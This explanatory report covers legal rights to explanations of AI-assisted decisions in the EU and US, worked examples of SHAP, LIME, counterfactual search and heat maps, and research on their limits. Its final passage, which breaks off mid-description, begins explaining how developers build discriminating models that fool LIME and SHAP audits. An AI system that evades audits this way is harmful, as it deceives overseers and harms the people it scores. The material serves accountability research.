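The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, contains a right designed for decisions in which people do take part. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the text as amended up to July 2026. It has these elements:

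- The person who asks must be subject to a decision that has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way, and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- She asks the deployer, not the provider.
- The deployer must have decided on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the act.
- She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

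Annex III includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 excludes the entry on critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic. EU or national law can make further exceptions. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so CK would have used the GDPR anyway.

Article 86 seems to have been written for cases like the refused benefit, where a caseworker made the decision with advice from a model and the man thinks the result harms him. He could ask what part the score played and what the main grounds for the refusal were. The article does not require the office to explain the model's logic. The explanation he could ask for is closer to one of the decision than of the system, which is also what Buijsman asks for.

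The woman whose breast scan a model cleared has no right to an explanation under Article 86. Software that reads medical images is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, and the act deals with medical devices in Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't cover. This omission is easier to defend for a scan than it would be for a decision about benefits, but it also applies to devices whose output leads a doctor to withhold treatment.

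#### Does it apply yet?

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with most of the act. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this moved the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Those obligations are in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the European Commission marks no amendment to it. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026.

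A deployer would have two good replies. First, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is also in Chapter III, so the delay arguably covers it too, and without that rule there may be no high-risk system for Article 86 to apply to. Second, systems already in use may be exempt. Orrick explains that the high-risk requirements will cover systems placed on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, and that systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The act's original wording exempts operators of older systems from the whole regulation, which would include Article 86.

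The second reply looks especially strong, because it would apply to nearly every system that banks and employers use today. An applicant in the EU can cite Article 86 in a letter and may get a helpful answer. But she would be unwise to rely on it alone before December 2027, and perhaps for some years after if the deployer keeps an old system unchanged.

Even a willing deployer may have little to pass on, because the amendment also postponed the provider's duty to supply information about the system.

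### Borrowers in the EU and German scoring law

From November 2026, a 2023 EU directive on consumer credit requires member states to protect people whose credit check involves automated processing of their data. They can ask the lender for a review and for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. The lender has these duties even if an employee made the final decision. Each member state implements the directive through its own laws, so the details may differ.

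Germany implements the EU's consumer credit directive through the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which takes effect on 20 November 2026. Lenders must promptly tell applicants when they refuse them credit. If the refusal resulted from a database query, the lender must also give the applicant the query result immediately and free of charge. Lenders must disclose when they have used automated processing to personalise an offer, and they may not use data from social networks in credit checks. These duties are modest, but an applicant who learns that a database entry caused the refusal at least knows where to look for a mistake.

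The Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) sets the rules for credit agencies themselves. The SCHUFA ruling cast doubt on whether section 31 of the act gave agencies a sufficient legal basis for scoring. A bill in the previous Bundestag would have replaced that section with section 37a. The science news service idw reported that the bill would have stopped companies from using people's names, home addresses or social-network data in their scores.

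The present government revived the idea and in February 2026 proposed adding section 37a through the consumer credit act, so that it too would take effect in November. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty but objected to an absolute ban on using address and account data, which it said would endanger established fraud prevention methods. Anyone invoking the section should therefore check which of the proposed bans are in the final text.

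A ban of this kind gives applicants something easier to check than an explanation does. If the law forbids an agency to use an applicant's address, she needs to know only whether the agency used it, not how much weight it carried. SCHUFA has meanwhile introduced a simpler score.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules under it, called Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its reasons. This applies whether a model, an employee or both made the decision, so it doesn't matter whether the decision counts as "solely automated".

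The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. These must be the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score. A lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored, and it cannot omit an important one because the applicant would find it odd.

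The official commentary on Regulation B requires little detail. It says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders also don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. Telling her what would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggests, would help her much more.

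A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies if the lender relied on a report from a credit agency. The lender must then name the agency and disclose the credit score it used, with the key factors that lowered the score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Employers must give job applicants a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it.

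No comparable statute covers public benefits, but the constitutional guarantee of due process offers some of the same protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients timely notice of its reasons, and a chance to answer them, before it ends their payments. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas relied on the same guarantee to let Houston teachers pursue a claim about scores from a secret model, which they could not check. The man refused a disability benefit would have a weaker claim if he was a first-time applicant, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether the guarantee protects people who do not yet receive a benefit.

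### Colorado and California

Two states have written broader rules for automated decisions, and both sets become important in January 2027.

In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which it replaced in May 2026 after industry objections and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies if an AI system's output was more than a trivial factor in the decision and affected the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people, even if the system did not make the decision alone. The law therefore covers many of the decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out.

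After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The notice must also tell her how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She can have incorrect data corrected, but the law does not require anyone to correct a score or a prediction. She can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

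The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the person who asked for the review has no express right to learn those factors. On this point the replacement gives her less than the 2024 act, which would have required deployers to tell her the principal reasons for the decision. The attorney general must issue rules on the content of the notices, and those rules could still narrow the gap.

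Colorado also takes the opposite approach to the EU on trade secrets. A deployer may decide for itself to withhold them and only has to tell the person that it has withheld something. The person cannot sue over this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that until 2030 he must generally give violators 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed. The firm also lists wide exemptions, including ones for most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law and for regulated medical devices, so a woman in Colorado would learn no more about her scan than one in Europe.

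The start date of 1 January 2027 is not certain. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), it depends on the attorney general finishing his rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that xAI had signalled it would file a new request for an injunction, and that a court order barred the attorney general from enforcing either the old law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on such a request.

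California's privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A consumer can ask how the system processed her data to produce its output about her and how the business used that output in its decision. This is the nearest American equivalent to the explanation that CK won, although a business may withhold trade secrets. A consumer can often opt out of the automated process, unless the business lets her appeal to a human instead.

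But the California rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them if an employee knows how to interpret the output, reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold under federal rules. The regulations will therefore probably be more useful to a rejected job applicant than to a rejected borrower, who can still use Regulation B.

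### What professional users can demand

Credit officers and doctors need information from the organisation that built the AI system, and the law treats them differently from the people they make decisions about.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people and describe any features that help explain its output. Providers owe this duty to deployers such as banks or hospitals, so a radiologist would have to get the instructions from her employer. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products.

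Colorado law places a similar duty on developers from January 2027. They must tell deployers about intended and harmful uses, known limitations and the categories of training data, as far as they know them. A developer that withholds information the deployer needs for its notices must say so.

US law on clinical software uses an incentive in place of a direct duty. Congress decided in 2016 that software which supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

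- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A developer can thus avoid device regulation by showing doctors the reasoning behind its software's output. The FDA revised its guidance on the test in January 2026, but it cannot remove the conditions because they are in the statute. The conditions give individual doctors no rights. A developer that prefers an opaque model can go through device regulation, where it may have to prove that the product is safe and effective. Software that reads breast scans counts as a device even if it comes with an explanation, because it analyses images.

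### Who can demand what, and from whom

The table leaves out most exemptions.

| Who can ask | Whom | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the EU whose personal data an organisation holds | That organisation | A copy of the data, and correction of errors (GDPR) | In force |
| A person in the EU subject to a significant, solely automated decision | The organisation that made it, or a credit agency whose score was decisive | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in plain language (GDPR, Article 15) | In force |
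| A data protection authority or court in the EU | An organisation that claims a trade secret | The withheld information, to decide how much the person may see | In force |
| A person in the EU whom a decision based on an Annex III system harms | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Literally from 2 August 2026, but deployers can dispute it, above all for existing systems |
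| An EU consumer whose credit check involved automated processing | The lender | An explanation, human intervention and a review (consumer credit directive) | From 20 November 2026, through national law |
| A consumer in Germany refused credit because of a database query | The lender | The result of the query, free of charge | From 20 November 2026 |
| A person refused credit in the US | The lender | The specific principal reasons, and details of any credit report used | In force |
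| A person in Colorado with an adverse outcome | The deployer | A description of the decision and the system's role, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027, subject to rulemaking and litigation |
| A consumer in California | A business whose system replaces human judgement | The logic applied to her data, and how the business used the output | By 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
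| A deployer in the EU | The provider | Instructions and the means to interpret the output (AI Act, Article 13) | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| A deployer in Colorado | The developer | Intended uses, limitations and categories of training data | From 1 January 2027, subject to litigation |
| A doctor in the US | Nobody directly | Developers who let her review the basis for recommendations can avoid device regulation | In force |

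## What do the common explanation methods compute?

A lender or scoring agency that must give someone an explanation has to compute it, and the law rarely specifies how. The best-known methods are Shapley values (SHAP), local linear approximation (LIME), counterfactual search and, for images, heat maps. The first three are simple enough to work through by hand for an invented credit score with only two inputs.

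| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 82 points | 60 points |
| Low income | 50 points | 40 points |

The pass mark is 75. The applicant has a low income and a short history, so she scores 40 points and is refused. The two inputs interact, so a high income has no single point value. It adds 20 points for someone with a short history but 32 for someone with a long one. Real models have many more inputs and many such interactions.

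### Shapley values

SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the model's inputs. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, building on earlier uses of Shapley's method.

1. Choose a reference case. Here it is someone with a high income and a long history, who scores 82.
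2. Change the reference's inputs into the applicant's, one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each step.
3. Do this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average the movements for each input.

If income changes first, the score falls from 82 to 50, a drop of 32, and the change in history then lowers it by another 10. If history changes first, the score falls by 22, and the change in income then lowers it by another 20. Income therefore gets −26, the average of −32 and −20, and history gets −16. Together they account for the whole 42-point gap.

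The general formula for input i, in a model with M inputs, is:

```
φ(i) = Σ  [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ]  ×  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
       S
```

S stands for each group of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the change in score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and all others keep the reference's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i. With two inputs, each fraction is one half.

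The applicant could easily misread the result. If her low income took 26 points off her score, she might expect a high income to add 26. It would add only 20, because the 26 is an average that includes a loss of 32 that applies only to people with a long history. Her score would rise to 60, and she would be refused again. A longer history alone would raise it to 50. If the pass mark were 65, the misreading would lead her to expect approval with 66 points.

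Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three of the following conditions. The inputs' shares and a base value must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. This is a strong reason to use Shapley values to divide the gap between the base value and the output, but the proof doesn't establish which gap to divide.

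The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, since twenty inputs form more than a million groups. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, which means that no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows. Analysts therefore use shortcuts such as Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, or Tree SHAP, which works on models built from decision trees.

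### Compared with whom?

Suppose the analyst compares the applicant with someone who has a high income and a short history, and who scores 60 and would also be refused. Both people have a short history, so history gets 0 and income gets −20. A letter based on these figures would not mention her history, although she cannot pass without a longer one. If the analyst instead uses the 50-point case as the reference, income gets 0 and history gets −10.

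Analysts often compare an applicant with many people at once. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that, for several common versions of the method, the result is the average of the Shapley values from comparing the applicant with each person separately. If the bank's past applicants divide equally among the four types in the table, their average score is 58. The applicant scores 18 points lower, with income accounting for 11.5 of those points and history for 6.5. If nearly all past applicants resembled her, both figures would be close to zero, but the bank would still have refused her.

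Merrick and Taly found the same effect in real data. They trained a model on records from the online lender Lending Club to predict who would default, and assumed that the lender would accept 15% of applications. One borrower with a high income had a predicted risk of 0.28, so the lender would have refused the application. The table shows how much four of the model's five inputs contributed to that risk.

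| Input | Compared with all applications | Compared with accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The lender would also have refused most of the applications in the first comparison, so this comparison mainly shows how the borrower differed from other people it would refuse. That is probably not what someone wants to know after a refusal. A US lender that took its "principal reasons" from the first column would have no grounds for mentioning the debt ratio.

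Averages can also hide an important input. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 rentals. The hour of the day contributed only about 3 on average, yet it had the largest effect in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references. It raised the prediction against some references and lowered it against others, so the effects cancelled out. The average was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15 when they used 100 randomly chosen references.

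Explanation methods also differ in how they treat inputs that tend to go together. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals company whose model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well they lift. In their invented data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it gives sex and lifting 0.05 each, because knowing that someone lifts well is enough to know he is a man. Kernel SHAP, which in practice treats the two inputs as independent, gives sex 0.10 and lifting nothing. The first calculation measures what each fact reveals about the likely score. Anyone checking the company for discrimination needs the second, which measures how the model uses each fact.

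### Local linear approximation (LIME)

A curve looks almost straight from close up. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to explain single predictions of any model. Their method, LIME, has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the original.
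4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, usually a sum of a few inputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

```
Σ  π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²  +  Ω(g)        where  π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )
z
```

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's file and z is an altered copy. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ω penalizes complicated formulas, and in practice it is often just a limit on the number of inputs.

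The copies closest to the applicant's file differ from it in one input. A fit to her own score and these two copies gives:

```
score = 40 + 20 (if income is high) + 10 (if history is long)
```

This formula predicts the effect of each single change exactly. For both changes together, it predicts 70 points and a refusal, but the model gives 82 points and a pass. An applicant who trusted the formula would conclude that nothing she could do would earn her a pass.

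If the analyst widens the neighbourhood until all four cases count equally, the best fit becomes 37 points plus 26 for income and 16 for history. It predicts 79 for both changes, which is a pass, but gives the applicant 37 points when she has 40. If the analyst instead forces the formula to match both her 40 points and the reference's 82, the best fit still gives 26 and 16, which are the Shapley values with the sign reversed. Lundberg and Lee show that, in general, a LIME-style fit with one particular set of weights gives the Shapley values. This method is called Kernel SHAP.

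Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful linear formula may not exist if the model bends sharply near the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem with the narrow fit above, because that formula matches all three of its cases perfectly and fails only on the fourth.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing that word were in the atheism group. A developer could act on this without knowing the exact weight of each word.

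### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for a changed file that would get a different result. The version by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, keeps the model fixed and searches for the file x′ that minimises:

```
λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]²  +  d(x, x′)
```

The first part penalises files whose score f(x′) is far from the target y′, and the second penalises files that are far from the applicant's own. The search starts from random values and adjusts them, and it raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The analyst repeats this from several starting points and keeps the result closest to the applicant's file, though the others can serve as alternative explanations.

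The applicant's case has only four possible files, so it doesn't need an optimiser. A high income alone gives 60 points and a long history alone gives 50, so both must change for her to pass. She learns what she would have needed to pass, but not which input matters more.

Real incomes and histories vary by degrees, so many combinations would reach 75 points. Which one counts as nearest depends on how the analyst compares, say, £1,000 of income with one year of history. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people:

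```
d(x, x′) = Σ  | x(k) − x′(k) | / MAD(k)
           k
```

MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

To show how much the distance matters, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and the network predicted below-average results. The search for what would have produced an average prediction gave three answers:

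| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, not adjusted for spread | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| The suggested distance | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The student and the network were the same each time. US grade averages are normally no higher than about 4, so the first answer is useless as advice.

The same experiment shows that a counterfactual may reveal little about discrimination. For two black students, the suggested distance produced answers of the form "if your exam score were higher and you were white". For three white students, including the one in the table, the answers never included race. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but a counterfactual that doesn't change it is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

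Their search also treats the inputs as independent, so it could suggest that someone have a credit history ten years longer while staying the same age. They defend this partly because a counterfactual can help people look for errors in their data, and a mistyped income doesn't alter the other entries. The defence is weaker for someone planning her next application, because she can't always change one fact without changing others.

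By now the bank could write to the applicant in at least four ways:

- Compared with someone with a high income and a long history, your income cost you 26 points and your history 16.
- Compared with someone with a high income and a short history, your income cost you 20 points and your history nothing.
- From where you are now, a high income would add 20 points and a long history 10.
- With a high income and a long history, you would have passed.

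All four statements are correct. Each answers a question that an analyst set by choosing a reference, a neighbourhood or a target. If her letter contained only the numbers, she could not tell which question they answered. Merrick and Taly want the recipient of the explanation to choose the reference. Deployers could at least state which reference they used.

### Heat maps for images

A medical image has thousands of pixels and no named inputs such as income. Analysts therefore usually colour the image to show which areas influenced the result. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute how strongly the score for a category c responds to a tiny change in each pixel:

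```
M(i, j) = | ∂S(c) / ∂I(i, j) |
```

I(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and S(c) is the score for the category. A pixel stands out on the map if a very small change in its brightness would change the score a lot. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the map does not show whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses the patterns that the network has detected in place of single pixels. A late layer of an image network holds a set of grids A(k), each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works out how much each grid matters for the category and adds them up:

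```
α(k) = average over the grid of  ∂S(c) / ∂A(k)
map  = ReLU( Σ α(k) × A(k) )
             k
```

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only areas that count in favour of the category remain. The analyst has to choose the category. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat if the analyst chooses "cat" and the dog if they choose "dog".

Because Grad-CAM drops negative values, a map for "cancer" could show the woman whose breast scan a model cleared which areas counted somewhat towards cancer, but not what outweighed them. The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14, so 196 cells covered the whole picture. A radiologist could see roughly which areas counted towards cancer, but not which fine details mattered.

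Other heat maps need a reference, as SHAP does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, blend a baseline image x′ gradually into the real image x and add up each pixel's influence along the way:

```
IG(i) = ( x(i) − x′(i) )  ×  ∫ ∂F( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂x(i)  dα        (α from 0 to 1)
```

These values, called integrated gradients, add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. The usual baseline is an all-black image. The first factor is then zero for every black pixel in the scan, so a black area gets a value of zero even if it affected the model's output.

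Two methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline for both numbers is 0, and the inputs are 1 and 3, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients give all the credit for that output to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

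The simplest way to explain a model's output for an image is to cover part of the image and see how the output changes, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps with a small fraction of the computation. Both methods show which parts of the image influenced the output, but a doctor still has to work out what in those parts mattered.

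### What each method can answer, and who can run it

Between them, the methods can answer three of the four questions an applicant might have. None can show that the decision was justified.

| Method | Request it can answer | What the analyst chooses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Why this result, compared with a reference; how the system works in general, if the analyst summarises many cases | Reference cases; how to treat linked inputs | Kernel SHAP: scores for invented files, and data on reference cases. Tree SHAP: the model itself |
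| LIME | Why this result, judged by similar files | Size of the neighbourhood; number of inputs shown | Scores for invented files |
| Counterfactual search | What would have changed the result | Target; distance; which inputs may change | Scores for invented files; the version by Wachter and colleagues normally uses the model itself |
| Heat maps | Why this result, but only where in the image | Category; baseline or covering patch | The network itself, or only its output if the analyst covers parts of the image |

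The applicant can hardly run these methods herself, since she submitted one file and received one result. A court's expert could run LIME without seeing the formula if the scoring agency agreed to score invented applicants. This would weaken the argument that an explanation must expose a trade secret. Computing time is not a major obstacle. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, though an image network took about ten minutes.

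The best-known methods have changed little since then. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reviewed 30 recent surveys covering over 100 explanation methods, and found that 91% of the methods appeared in fewer than ten surveys. The methods they then assessed include SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a counterfactual search that returns several different answers. They also assessed partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies and so describe the system in general. They left out heat maps such as Grad-CAM because they covered only methods that work on any type of model. The methods researchers discuss in surveys may also differ from those that banks and hospitals use. Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP highest overall for explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act, but the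 rating is based on their own 1-to-5 judgements, which they revised from a first draft by ChatGPT.

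## How far can these explanations be trusted?

Even a correctly computed explanation can give people a wrong idea of the model. The best-known tests of this date from 2018 to 2022. Later work has qualified some of their findings but has not solved the basic problem.

### Heat maps and edge detectors

Suppose the hospital gives a heat map to the woman whose scan the model cleared, and the map highlights tissue that a radiologist would also have looked at. This seems to confirm that the model works sensibly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all.

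In their first test, they took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, so a map that describes the network should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed however many layers they randomized. Combining it with Grad-CAM did no better.

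In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. For a picture of a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. They argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

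With integrated gradients, observers could still make out the bird in a photograph after much of the network had been randomized, although the information about which pixels counted for or against the category disappeared almost immediately. The method multiplies each pixel's influence by the pixel itself, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network does. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A radiologist therefore can't judge a heat map by whether it looks reasonable.

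The main reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. With a single object on a plain background, presumably almost any method will highlight the object. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) still treats the original tests as a turning point and counts only two methods that fully passed them. Researchers continue to run the tests on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it shows the right thing.

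### Several methods, one case

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

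The researchers then measured the disagreement by applying LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four data sets. One held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had rated, and another held twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

- For a neural network trained on the defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some people.
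- The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, perhaps because there were more inputs to rank.
- For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.
- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both worked with whole regions of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two gradient-based methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

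About two dozen practitioners and researchers were shown pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. The bank in the invented example could write the applicant four different letters, all correct, because each answered a different question. But the practitioners had no agreed way to tell whether explanations disagreed for this reason or because a method had failed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, to a degree the developer controls. That might help if the training also makes the model simpler, but two methods can agree on the same mistake.

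### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether people can use a feature attribution to predict what the model would do if an input changed. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference cases. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's share depends only on its own contribution.

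A model that scores people on income alone shows the source of the problem. An applicant who earns £30,000 scores 40, and the reference case, who earns £50,000, scores 66. Income is the only input, so its share must be the whole difference, −26. The score might climb steadily from 40 to 66 as income rises, or it might first dip to 38 at £32,000 and then climb to 66. A £2,000 raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, but the explanation she gets is −26 in both cases.

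The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Someone reads an attribution and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the applicant's file, for example that a slightly higher income would raise the score or that it would lower it. Whatever rule they use to read the attribution,

```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are measured on the model for which the rule performs worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the applicant's file and changes it further away, which can give the attribution any value.

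There are two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference cases lie outside the range in question. One training example outside it is enough. (The proof could also cover inputs with a limited set of values, if there are more than a few.)
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces joined together. Ordinary neural networks can form these.

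The result means that someone who knows nothing else about the model can't conclude from SHAP values that a higher income would help, or that the model ignores an input with a share of zero. It doesn't apply to someone who knows that the model is a simple weighted sum, or to the earlier table with its four possible applicants. It also doesn't cover LIME or counterfactual search, or show that SHAP misdescribes any particular bank's model.

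A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, including one of credit applications, and changed inputs by up to a tenth of their range. They tested whether each explanation method could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and whether it could spot the inputs that made a real difference. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

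People do draw the kind of conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The same mistake could affect explanations under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result, but a scoring agency can't determine that from a SHAP chart.

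A bank can run its model again with different data, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In their example, someone wants to know whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs. If the model's output can't jump too sharply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. That is little work for a bank with an ordinary scoring model, but an applicant can't do it.

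*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 result that neither feature attributions nor counterfactual explanations are informative about arbitrarily complex models. A counterfactual can be true of the file it describes and still reveal nothing about how the model would treat a file that differs by a pound.

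### Models built to look fair

A model's developer can also deliberately make its explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate against real people but look harmless when an analyst examines them with LIME or SHAP.

The trick exploits the way the methods gather information. LIME and Kernel SHAP score large numbers of altered files, and many of these don't resemble any real person's. If an analyst varies age and credit history separately, for instance, some files will describe a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A lender could combine three components:

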